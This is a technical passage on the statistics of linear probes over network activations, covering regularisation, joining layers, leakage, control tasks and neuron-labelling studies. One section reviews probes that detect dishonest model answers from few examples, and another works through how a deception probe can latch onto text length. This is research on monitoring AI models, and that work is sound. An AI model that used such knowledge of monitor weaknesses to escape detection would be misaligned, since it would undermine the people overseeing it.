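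An invented case shows how much depends on where the signal lies. Suppose that half of 600 texts have some property, and that every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a layer that carries the signal, the averages of the two classes are 2 apart along a single direction, which the researcher doesn't know. A very strong ridge penalty makes w proportional to the difference between the two class averages in the training data. The approximate results are:

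| Input | Training accuracy | AUROC on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| One layer with the signal | 99.7% | 0.69 |
| 32 layers, signal in only one | 100% | 0.54 |
| 32 exact copies of the layer with the signal | 99.7% | 0.69 |
| 32 layers, each with its own signal and noise | 100% | 1.00 |

Training accuracy is nearly the same in every row. Adding 31 uninformative layers makes the probe nearly useless, because chance differences in the 127,000 added coordinates outweigh the real difference. If the 31 added layers each carry independent evidence, the probe becomes nearly perfect.

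Real activations tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, which helps the probe generalise. If the noise in the single layer filled only 100 of the 4,096 directions, including the signal's direction, the AUROC would rise from 0.69 to 0.90. Training accuracy would fall to about 86 per cent because the probe would have less noise to fit.

### Effective capacity and the size of each layer

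A probe's capacity thus depends on the penalty and on how the data spread out, as well as on the number of weights. Statisticians summarise this as the effective degrees of freedom:

df(λ) = s₁/(s₁ + λ) + s₂/(s₂ + λ) + … + sₙ/(sₙ + λ)

Each s is an eigenvalue of the table of inner products and measures how much the examples vary along one direction. The formula is exact for ridge regression with a squared-error loss and a useful guide for logistic regression. Suppose there are 600 examples, and s is 1,000 in ten directions and 1 in the other 590. The probe then has about 600 degrees of freedom when λ is close to zero and about 15 when λ is 100.

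Joining layers changes the degrees of freedom even if the added layers contain no new information. Joining 32 identical copies of the layer would multiply every s by 32 and, at the same λ, raise the degrees of freedom from 15 to about 153. A researcher comparing a single-layer probe with a whole-network probe therefore needs to choose λ separately for each, because otherwise the comparison partly measures the difference in effective penalty.

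Layers with large activations also dominate the sum. An inner product grows with the lengths of both vectors, so a layer whose vectors are 30 times as long as another's counts 900 times as much for the same similarity. Later layers often have longer residual vectors because every block adds to the stream. The simplest remedy is to rescale each layer before joining them. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) joined activations from all layers of image classifiers and scaled each layer's part to length 1. This worked better than leaving the activations unscaled, and better than rescaling every coordinate separately, as Bajwa and Poesio did for their single-layer probe.

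The residual stream creates a bias that rescaling doesn't remove. What one layer adds to the stream can persist, so the joined vector may contain the same signal many times. To raise the score by 1 using a signal of strength 1 in one layer, a probe needs a weight of 1, which adds λ to the ridge penalty. If k layers repeat the signal, a weight of 1/k in each has the same effect and adds only λ/k. A ridge penalty therefore favours information that persists through many layers over information that appears in only a few. To avoid this, a researcher could join what each block adds to the stream instead of the stream after each layer.

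### Other penalties and ways to shorten the vector

Each of the common remedies for overfitting rests on an assumption about where the information is:

| Remedy | What it does | When it suits the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Penalises the sum of squared weights | Many coordinates each carry a little, in directions of large variation |
| Lasso | Penalises the sum of absolute weights | A few coordinates carry nearly everything |
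| Elastic net | Combines both penalties | A few sets of correlated coordinates carry the signal |
| Group lasso | Penalises the length of each group's weight vector | Whole groups, such as layers, are irrelevant |
| Principal components | Keeps the k directions of greatest variance | The property varies along those directions |
| Random projection | Replaces the vector with k random weighted sums | The classes are far enough apart to survive small errors |

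The lasso, or L1 penalty, sets some weights to exactly zero because its pull does not weaken as a weight shrinks. A neuron's weight stays at zero unless using the neuron reduces the loss by more than λ per unit of weight. The ridge penalty's pull fades near zero, so it makes weights small but rarely removes them. Ridge also gives the same predictions if a layer's activations are rotated, because rotation leaves all inner products unchanged. The lasso's result depends on the individual axes, so it makes most sense for hidden units, where the axes have a special status.

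Selecting few neurons limits memorisation. There are about 2¹⁷⁷ ways to choose 16 hidden units from a layer of 14,336, and with 600 examples each choice can separate about 2¹⁰⁴ labellings. A probe that can use any 16 neurons can therefore fit at most about 2²⁸¹ of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings, which is a negligible share. The lasso's weakness is that it selects inconsistently among correlated neurons. If the same signal appears at the same coordinate in ten successive layers, the lasso tends to keep one or two of those neurons, and may keep different ones if the sample of texts changes slightly. The elastic net spreads weight over the correlated neurons, but adds a second penalty strength to tune.

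Group lasso needs a definition of the groups. Evci and colleagues had up to 397 output classes, so each activation had a separate weight for each class, and they treated those weights as a group. The relevance of activation i was the length of its group:

sᵢ = √(wᵢ₁² + wᵢ₂² + …)

Their joined vector could contain more than a million numbers, while each task had 1,000 training images, and they report that a classifier trained on the full vector overfits. They trained once with the group penalty, ranked the activations by sᵢ and kept the top fraction, which they chose by cross-validation on the training set. They then trained a new classifier on the kept activations, without a penalty. With only two classes and one weight per neuron, each group has a single member, so the method becomes the ordinary lasso. For a whole-network probe, a researcher could instead make each layer a group, so that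 the penalty removes entire layers.

Ridge shrinks the fit along a direction of spread s by the factor s/(s + λ). Reducing the activations to principal components is harsher, because it keeps some directions in full and drops the rest. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used principal components on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. They inserted an error into the model's written reasoning, let it continue, and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. For each layer they joined the activations at three token positions, which gave 10,752 coordinates, and reduced them to 128 components. Dropping positions changed accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the longer vector added little.

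The method fails if the property lies in a direction of small variance. In the earlier example of noise cancelling, neuron B carries only the noise that hides neuron A's signal. Nearly all the variance lies along A + B, where the AUROC is about 0.53. The difference A − B separates the classes perfectly but has only about 0.25 per cent of the variance, so a researcher who kept only the first component would discard it. A very strong ridge penalty would hide it too.

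Random projection makes each new coordinate a randomly weighted sum of all the old ones, without using the labels or the variance. It preserves inner products with small errors that shrink as k, the number of new coordinates, grows. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that about 5,500 dimensions are enough to keep all squared distances between 600 points within 10 per cent of their original values. That shortens the whole-network vector by a factor of 24, which saves memory and computing time. But 5,500 is far more than 600, so a probe on the shorter vector can still fit random labels perfectly and needs a penalty.

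### Control tasks and description length

Held-out accuracy can also mislead if the probe has learned the task by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher gives every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be class 3 and "run" always class 1. The same kind of probe then learns these labels and predicts them for new occurrences of the words. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a high score shows that the probe can recognise words and memorise an arbitrary list. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

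The check works because words recur in the test data. Many whole-network probes classify entire texts, each of which appears only once. If a researcher gave every text a random label, any probe would score at chance on held-out texts, whether or not it could memorise the training labels. A useful control assigns the random labels to something that recurs across texts, such as a name, a topic or a template.

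In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring description length, the number of bits one person needs to send the labels to another when both have the activations. In the online version, the sender transmits the first batch of labels without using a probe, at one bit per label if there are two classes. Both people then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one. A label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p. They retrain after every batch, and the description length is the total number of bits sent.

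Suppose there are 600 labels in batches of 75, 75, 150 and 300. A probe that learns quickly might need 75 bits for the first batch, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 bits per label in the other three, for a total of 75 + 45 + 60 + 60 = 240 bits. A slower one might need 1, 0.8 and 0.2 bits per label in those three, for a total of 330. Both perform equally well in the final batch, but the second has a longer description length because it needed more examples to get there. This makes the measure well suited to comparing one layer with many, where the longer vector may eventually do as well but take more data. The measure also penalises overconfidence, since a true label that the probe gives a probability of 0.001 takes about 10 bits to encode.

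Another approach compares the probe with a classifier that has no access to the network. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 open models for facts about the spelling of words, such as a word's last letter. Instead of running a random-label control, they trained simple predictors on surface facts, such as a word's length and the set of letters in it, and credited a probe only with its accuracy above the best of these. After three examples in the prompt, probes could still predict the last letter when the prompt no longer asked for it. They kept about half of their original advantage over always guessing the most common letter, but none of their advantage over the surface predictors.

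### Leakage from the test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test examples influences the probe or the choices made in building it. The worst form for a whole-network probe is selecting neurons on the full dataset before splitting it. Suppose all 131,072 coordinates are independent noise and the labels of 600 texts are random. A researcher ranks the coordinates by how much they differ between the classes across all 600 texts, keeps the top 100, and then sets aside a test set. The selected coordinates also differ between the classes in the test texts, because the ranking included those texts. A probe on these coordinates would have a test AUROC of about 0.98, although its true AUROC on new texts is 0.5. Real neurons are correlated, which reduces the effect, but with so many candidates it remains a serious risk. Every step in building the probe that uses labels should therefore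 use only the training texts.

Choosing the best layer by its test score is the same mistake with far fewer candidates. To measure its effect, Acharya and colleagues fitted probes at 12 evenly spaced layers of each model, with 800 examples for each of their original tasks, and compared the accuracy of the peak layer with that of a layer chosen on other portions of the data. Averaged by task, the peak layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher. The gap was no larger in deeper models. The probes used to choose the layer for one portion had partly trained on that portion, so the true overestimate may differ somewhat.

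An error of up to two percentage points is smaller than many differences between probes, but it is large enough to decide a close comparison between the best layer and the whole network. The error favors the single-layer probe if the researcher reports its best layer's score, because a whole-network probe involves no choice of layer. More candidate layers or fewer test examples would tend to increase the error.

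Having related examples in both training and test can distort results much more. In an early version of the same study, with a pool of only about 100 words, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model identified a word's most frequent letter with an accuracy of 1.000 under random splits because it had memorised the words. When the researchers kept each word entirely in training or in test, accuracy was 0.358, against 0.309 for always guessing the most common answer. That score was misleadingly low because each training portion had only about 26 words. With a pool of 6,000 words and the same kind of split, accuracy was 0.845 against a baseline of 0.256. Jia and Mu also kept all variants of a question on the same side of the split, though in their data an ordinary random split changed the results by at most 2 points.

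### Probes trained on a few positive examples

Examples are scarcest for rare behaviour. A developer may have thousands of records of a model behaving well and only a few of it misbehaving. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the extra negative examples help or whether it is better to train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

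They used two tasks, detecting spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and detecting dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. They varied the number of positive examples from 1 to 150. The unbalanced training sets had 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for honesty. In their linear probes, each class had equal total weight in the loss. The table gives the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. The recall figures are for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

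| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives clearly helped when positives were very scarce, probably because they show how activations vary for reasons unrelated to the property. The benefit mostly disappeared with more positives, and it did not carry over reliably to a new kind of spam. Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling them with real examples, but ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made the results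 worse.

The title is stronger than this evidence supports. The authors acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for current models. They also had no validation set for choosing among probe types, so they appear to have picked the top five by test score. The study probed only one layer per model (layer 20 of Gemma and layer 50 of Llama), so it gives no evidence on whether a whole-network probe can work with a handful of positives. In the invented example above, where one layer out of 32 carried the signal, even 300 positives were too few.

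### Accidental cues

Held-out data can't reveal that a classifier relies on a cue if the cue correlates with the label throughout the dataset. Acharya and colleagues found such cues when they probed for how often a given letter occurs in a word. Their dataset had equal numbers of words for each count, but only fairly long words contain a letter three times, so length alone predicted the count with an accuracy of 0.439, compared with 0.311 for the most common answer. After they balanced length, surface predictors did even better, at 0.61, because the queried letter and the number of repeated letters also predicted the count. Accuracy fell to 0.404 only in a third version of the dataset.

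In Jia and Mu's study, the cue was in the labels. They first labelled the model's continuations using a rule based on words such as "wait" and "actually", and some of the errors they had inserted contained those words. Probes predicted these labels with 99.9 per cent accuracy. When a language model assigned the labels instead, accuracy on the same activations was 75.0 per cent.

A whole-network probe can use more of these cues than a single-layer probe because it has access to every layer. Early layers in particular hold surface information. Acharya and colleagues found that, for the last letter of a word, about 70 per cent of the signal at the word's own tokens was present in the embedding, before any layer had processed it.

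The ridge penalty can make this worse, because it favours signals that are repeated across many layers. Suppose deception shows in 10 of 32 layers and text length shows in all 32, with equal strength in each, and the deceptive texts in the training data are always longer than the honest ones. A strongly penalised probe separates the classes by 10 + 32 = 42 units, of which 32 come from length. If the deceptive texts in a new dataset are shorter, the separation becomes 10 − 32 = −22, and the probe ranks honest texts as more deceptive. A probe on one of the 10 layers would have a separation of 1 − 1 = 0 and do no better than chance. Held-out texts from the original dataset would not reveal either failure, because length still predicts the label there.

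## Checking many neurons with one classifier

To verify a claim that certain neurons respond to a concept, a researcher has to test it on new data, because they chose the label to fit the examples that suggested the claim. The claim may be about one neuron, such as "this neuron responds to crosswalks", or about a set of neurons that together carry a concept. A classifier trained on all the neurons at once is a good test of a claim about a set, but it gives only weak evidence about any single neuron.

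### Checking one neuron at a time

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues developed a check for single neurons. They trained an image network, ResNet50V2, to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers. They then studied the 64 units in its last hidden layer.

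To find a label for a neuron, they ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the neuron's highest activation. Photographs that produced at least 80 per cent of this maximum became positive examples, and those that produced 20 per cent or less became negative examples. Neuron 1 had a maximum of 10.90, so its positive examples produced activations of at least 8.72 and its negative examples at most 2.18.

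They labelled the neurons by concept induction, a form of logical reasoning that searches for a description that fits the positive examples and not the negative ones. The descriptions came from a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories, which the researchers linked to lists of the objects in each photograph. The score of a description E is its coverage:

coverage(E) = (positive examples that fit E + negative examples that do not) / all examples

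The best description for neuron 1 was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. But high coverage is weak evidence. Every active neuron had a label with a coverage above 0.96, including neurons whose labels later failed. If a neuron has 10 positive examples and 990 negative ones, a description that fits no photograph has a coverage of 0.99.

To test the labels on new photographs, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and ran four-fifths of the results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its images activated the neuron. Fourteen of the 64 neurons were never active, and 20 of the other 50 had confirmed labels.

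They used the remaining images to compare each neuron's activations on target and non-target images with a Mann–Whitney test. This test ranks the images by activation and checks whether the target images rank higher than chance would explain. Its statistic, divided by the number of possible pairs of one target and one non-target image, is the neuron's AUROC. Nineteen of the 20 confirmed labels passed at the 5 per cent level, and "building" failed. With 20 tests at that level, on average one label would pass by luck even if none were right. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the level by the number of tests. At the corrected level of 0.0025, 17 labels passed.

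The 2023 version of the study counts a neuron as "activated" when it reaches 80 per cent of its maximum, but this is inconsistent with the study's own results. If 43 of the 47 crosswalk images in the final test had reached that threshold, 8.72, the average activation over all 47 would be at least 7.98, but it was 4.17. A later study by the same group lists the same percentages for any activation above zero, a much lower threshold.

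### Labelled neurons also respond to other things

The crosswalk neuron was active on 88.7 per cent of crosswalk images and on 28.9 per cent of the other images. The neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip that divides two sides of a highway, was active on 95.5 per cent of its target images and on 85.0 per cent of the others. Its label still counted as confirmed because the rule doesn't use non-target images. If one image in 20 shows a central reservation, 5.6 per cent of the images that activate this neuron would show one, barely more than the 5 per cent among all images.

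This kind of check also can't show which of two similar labels is better. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label the same neurons. GPT-4 labelled neuron 1 "street scene", and the neuron was active on 92.1 per cent of street scenes and 29.9 per cent of other images. The rates for "crosswalk" are almost the same. A researcher would need street scenes without crosswalks to find out which label is better.

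A check can also fail because of the label. Concept induction labelled neuron 6 "dishcloth and toaster", which failed because only 16.0 per cent of the target images activated the neuron. GPT-4 labelled the same neuron "kitchen", and 86.6 per cent of kitchen images activated it. GPT-4's labels were confirmed for 27 neurons, compared with 20 for concept induction, but they were broader and more repetitive, with 14 distinct labels compared with 19.

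Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, applied the check to an LSTM, a kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. The LSTM sorted news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. They labelled 53 neurons in its last hidden layer, using words typical of the articles that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences with each neuron's concepts and 20 without them.

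On half of these sentences, 31 labels met the 80 per cent threshold. On the other half, 25 of the 31 met it again, and 23 of these also passed the Mann–Whitney test. For 20 of the 25, the reported test statistic is the most extreme value possible with ten sentences of each kind, which means that every target sentence activated the neuron more strongly than every non-target sentence. But seven of the 25 neurons had the same label, made up of "Iraq", "Baghdad" and "Gaza Strip". A neuron that responded to world news in general would probably have passed too, unless the non-target sentences included other world news.

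### Groups of neurons with related labels

A neuron that responds to many things may still be useful alongside others. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tested this on groups of neurons from the image network. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ possible groups, about 18 billion billion, so they considered only neurons with related labels. They counted a group as active if all its neurons were active. For "skyscraper" the results were:

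| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Under this rule, adding a neuron can only lower both rates. The rate for other images fell much faster, so the group is a better skyscraper detector than neuron 22 alone. If the four neurons' errors were independent, all four would be active on only about 7 per cent of the other images. The actual rate was 13.1 per cent, so the neurons tend to respond to the same wrong images.

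Dalal and colleagues call the rate for other images an error margin and mistakenly interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. Their "buffet" neuron exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum on 12.4 per cent of images without a buffet, so they conclude that at most about 12.4 per cent of its detections would be wrong. But the true share also depends on how common buffets are. If one image in 100 shows a buffet, about 92 per cent of the detections would be wrong even if the neuron detected every buffet.

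The rates also vary with the source of the images. On photographs from the collection used to train the network, the buffet neuron exceeded the threshold on 25.8 per cent of images without a buffet. Most of the published rates were lower on this collection than on the Google images, and 72 of 132 comparisons showed a significant decrease. The researchers then tested the significant comparisons alone and found a decrease with a p-value of about 0.0000006, but this adds no further evidence because they had selected those comparisons for showing a decrease.

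### The argument for one joint classifier

Instead of testing neurons or small groups separately, a researcher could train one classifier on all of them. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Testing thousands of neurons separately gives many false positives, while one classifier needs only one test on held-out data.
2. A joint classifier can use groups of neurons that separate tests would miss.
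3. A joint classifier ranks all the neurons on the same data.

Each is partly right.

#### False positives

Suppose none of the 131,072 residual coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B is related to a concept. Testing each one at the 5 per cent level would give 131,072 × 0.05 ≈ 6,554 false positives on average. Correlations between coordinates don't change this average, but they make the actual number more variable.

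A whole-network probe gives a single score. With 60 positive and 60 negative held-out texts, its AUROC would fall between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95 per cent of the time by chance alone. An AUROC well above 0.60 is therefore evidence that the activations contain information related to the label.

This argument applies to uncorrected tests. The Bonferroni correction would require each neuron to reach a p-value below 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004, and would keep the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent. Strong neurons would still pass. The crosswalk neuron's absolute z-score was 8.92, above the corrected threshold of about 5.1.

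The correction makes weak neurons very hard to find. With 300 texts in each class, one of the weak neurons from the earlier illustration of pooling would pass an uncorrected test about 69 per cent of the time and a corrected one about 0.4 per cent of the time. Yet a hundred of them with independent noise together made a good classifier. A joint classifier therefore has an advantage when a signal is weak and spread over many neurons.

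Testing neurons separately works better than a joint classifier when a single neuron carries a strong signal. Suppose one of the 131,072 neurons separates the classes by 2 standard deviations and the rest are noise. With 300 texts per class, its z-score would be about 24, so even the corrected test would find it easily. A whole-network probe with a very strong ridge penalty would have an AUROC of only about 0.54, as in the earlier case where one layer out of 32 carried the signal. A lasso penalty would work better here, but the researcher would have to know or discover that. The failure of a joint classifier is therefore weak evidence that no neuron carries the concept.

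A researcher also can't tell from a single test which neurons are responsible. If the researcher uses the classifier's weights to pick some of them, the choice is again among 131,072 candidates, so claims about the chosen neurons need a separate test on new data.

#### Groups

Unlike separate tests, a joint classifier can cancel noise and pool weak signals. Dalal and colleagues chose groups of neurons in advance by looking for related labels, but a joint classifier doesn't need this step. It can also weight the neurons instead of requiring all of them to be active.

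However, the classifier may create a combination that the network never uses, like the red-triangle probe described earlier. It can also give a large weight to a neuron that doesn't respond to the concept, such as the noise-cancelling neuron B. This helps prediction, but the claim being tested was that certain neurons respond to the concept.

#### Ranking

When the neurons were checked one at a time, each had its own label and images. This makes it hard to compare the skyscraper neuron's 99.4 per cent with the crosswalk neuron's 88.7 per cent, because one set of images may have been easier than the other. A joint classifier instead learns all its weights from the same examples.

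A researcher interested in one concept could also test every neuron separately on the same texts, computing an AUROC for each. This would rank neurons by how well each one detects the concept alone, whereas a neuron's classifier weight depends on which other neurons are included. Weights also vary with the regularization penalty and the scale of the activations, so they are an uncertain measure of a neuron's importance.

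#### A joint success does not confirm the labels

The main objection is that a successful joint classifier shows that the set of neurons carries the information, not that any neuron's label is right. In the 2024 image study, for example, Dalal and colleagues also trained joint classifiers on the same 64 neurons. They used support vector machines, which try to leave a wide gap between the classes. The linear version uses a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, like a linear probe. Its mean accuracy on test images was 91.5 per cent over 69 concepts, and a nonlinear version did no better.

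The table compares the joint classifier with the neuron that had each concept as its label:

| Concept | Labelled neuron active on target images | Labelled neuron active on other images | Accuracy of joint linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyscraper (neuron 22) | 99.4% | 54.9% | 97.4% |
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% | 93.6% |
| Casserole | 45.2% | 36.4% | 97.5% |
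| River water | 31.8% | 22.3% | 93.8% |
| Sideboard | 21.0% | 29.7% | 92.0% |
| Fire hydrant | 5.7% | 13.2% | 92.5% |

The joint classifier did about as well on concepts whose neuron labels had failed as on those whose labels were confirmed. The "fire hydrant" neuron was active less often on fire hydrants than on other images, but the classifier using all 64 neurons could distinguish fire-hydrant images with 92.5 per cent accuracy. This score is therefore not evidence for the neuron's label.

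Even the claim about the set is uncertain, because fire hydrants are usually outdoors and the joint classifier may have detected streets instead. GPT-4 labelled the same neuron "street scene", and the neuron was active on 68.9 per cent of street scenes and 14.3 per cent of other images.

To test whether a particular set of neurons carries a concept, a researcher can train a classifier on those neurons alone. The researcher then needs to compare its accuracy with that of classifiers trained on other sets of the same size, since almost any large set might do well.

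### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

An older study made this comparison with the neurons at the top and bottom of a classifier's own ranking. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018; published in 2019) trained joint classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic tags from the activations of LSTM translation models and language models, a method it called Linguistic Correlation Analysis. A neuron was one coordinate of an LSTM's hidden states. In the translation models, the classifier used activations from the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. The encoder had 2,000 neurons in two layers.

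The training data came from 20,000 sentences, in which automatic taggers had labelled each word. The classifier had one weight for every pair of neuron and tag, and its loss was

loss = −Σ log P(correct tag) + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

The two penalties make this an elastic net. Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001, which barely reduced accuracy.

#### Ranking by weight mass

The method then ranks the neurons by their weights. For each tag, it adds up the absolute values of the weights to get the tag's total weight mass. It selects the neurons with the largest weights until they account for a small percentage of this mass, and pools the selected neurons over all tags. It then raises the percentage step by step and ranks each neuron by when it is first selected.

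For example, suppose there are four neurons and two tags:

| Tag | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 5 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Verb | 1 | 0 | −6 | 3 |

Each tag has a total mass of 10. Neuron 1 has the largest weight for nouns and neuron 3 for verbs, so these two come first. Nouns also need neuron 2 above 50 per cent, and verbs also need neuron 4 above 60 per cent. The signs of the weights don't matter because a neuron can indicate a tag by having an unusually low activation.

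#### Masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. For masking, they kept the trained classifier as it was and set all but the top or bottom neurons to zero in the test data. For retraining, they fitted a new classifier on the kept neurons alone. The results for English parts of speech in the translation model were:

| Neurons kept | Accuracy after masking | Accuracy after retraining |
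|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

With all the neurons, accuracy was 93.5 per cent. The large gap after masking was nearly guaranteed, because the bottom neurons are those with the smallest weights and the classifier can predict very little from them alone. The gap therefore does little to support the researchers' conclusion that the ranking was correct. The bottom neurons scored 15.8 per cent, close to the 14.3 per cent scored by a classifier with penalties so strong that it had effectively no weights.

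Retraining is the better test of what information the neurons carry, and the gap after retraining was only 8.5 points. A new classifier trained on the 200 neurons that the first classifier used least still tagged four out of five words correctly, so those neurons must carry much of the same information as the top neurons. The first classifier used them little because it could get that information from other neurons. A low rank in a joint classifier is therefore no evidence that a neuron is unrelated to the concept, and ranking high doesn't mean that it is necessary.

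A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag was 91.6 per cent accurate. The full classifier beat this by 1.9 points, and none of the retrained classifiers in the table reached it. A set of neurons that identifies common words could therefore score well without representing grammar, so the bottom group's 80.6 per cent may partly reflect word identity.

The ranking made more difference in the language model than in the translation model. A classifier retrained on the top 10 per cent of the language model's neurons identified English parts of speech with 85.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.4 per cent for the bottom 10 per cent. Across all the properties tested, the gap averaged 25.5 points in language models and 12.8 in translation models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models spread information more widely, but note that the architectures also differed, since the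 translation encoder read sentences in both directions and the language model in only one.

#### Focused and distributed categories

The number of neurons needed to reach 25 per cent of a tag's weight mass is a rough measure of how widely information about that tag is spread. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen neurons in the translation models. The end of a sentence and question adverbs such as "where" each needed fewer than ten, and months needed only a couple. Among semantic categories, locations were spread over many neurons.

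The more distributed categories are mostly open classes, which have many members and keep gaining new ones. This makes sense if separate neurons respond to different kinds of noun or verb. But the neuron count also depends on the penalties, because a stronger L1 penalty concentrates the weight on fewer neurons.

Some of the top neurons were easy to interpret. One responded most to the names of months, although "presidential" was also among its ten strongest words. Another responded to negation words such as "no", "not" and "neither". A third had strongly positive activations for present-tense verbs like "supports" and strongly negative ones for past-tense verbs. Unlike the classifier's accuracy, these examples directly support the labels of individual neurons, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, not as a systematic check.

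#### Which neurons the translation depends on

To find out which neurons the translation model used, Dalvi and colleagues ablated neurons in the model itself. They compared the classifier's ranking of neurons with a second ranking that needed no labels. For the second ranking, they trained three models on different parts of the data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. The idea is that independently trained models tend to learn the same important features.

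Ablating the top 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while ablating the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ablating neurons in the order of the part-of-speech or semantic ranking lowered the score less than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. So the neurons that best predicted the tags were of some use to the translation model, but others mattered more.

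The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) attributes this to the kind of information the neurons encode. Neurons for word position, conjunctions and punctuation dominated the cross-model ranking, and this information apparently mattered more to the output than the linguistic properties the classifier was trained to find. However, when Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict word position, its top neurons were also near the top of the cross-model ranking.

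### The same method on pretrained transformers

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, extended the method to four pretrained models, including the transformers BERT and XLNet. They joined all 13 layers of BERT, counting the embedding layer, into one vector of 9,984 coordinates and trained a whole-network probe on it. They then retrained on the top-ranked neurons, adding more until accuracy was within half a point of the full probe's. For BERT, the results were:

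| Task | Neurons needed | Accuracy, all neurons | Accuracy, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 1,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| CCG tags | 1,500 | 92.2% | 92.4% |

A CCG tag describes how a word combines with its neighbours, so predicting one requires more knowledge of the sentence's structure than predicting a part of speech. The classifier needed at most 15 per cent of the neurons for each of the four tasks, so most of the whole-network vector was redundant. But the bottom group in the 2018 study suggests that other sets of neurons could also be sufficient.

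The smaller probes were also less able to memorise. Durrani and colleagues tested this with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in which the labels are random. The part-of-speech probe predicted these labels with 81.6 per cent accuracy on the test data when it used all 9,984 neurons, and with 64.2 per cent accuracy when it used only the 400 selected neurons. Its accuracy on the real task hardly changed. The full probe's high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than it seems.

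They also changed how the penalties are chosen. For each pair of λ₁ and λ₂, they calculated

S = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_unpenalised − A_penalised)

where A_top and A_bottom are the accuracies after masking all but the top or bottom 20 per cent of neurons, and the other two are the accuracies of the full probe without and with the penalties. They chose the pair with the highest S. This replaced a slow manual search, but it favours penalties that produce a large gap between top and bottom neurons, so the gap is even less useful as a test of the ranking.

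Comparing the top-ranked neurons with random ones is more informative. With 80 per cent of BERT's neurons masked, part-of-speech accuracy was 90.2 per cent when the top neurons were kept and 28.5 per cent when random ones were. For CCG tags, the figures were 75.1 and 71.1 per cent. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about complex syntax is spread redundantly over the network. For a property like this, a joint classifier can show that the network carries the information, but its ranking gives little reason to single out particular neurons.

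## Why reading several layers can help

There is an obvious objection to joining layers. A network computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer can't contain anything about the input that the earlier one lacked. Alain and Bengio discuss this in terms of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For a label Y and successive layers h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on,

I(Y; h₀) ≥ I(Y; h₁) ≥ I(Y; h₂) ≥ …

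where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another to someone with unlimited computing power. Since the first layer determines all the others, the whole-network vector has exactly as much information about Y as h₀ alone.

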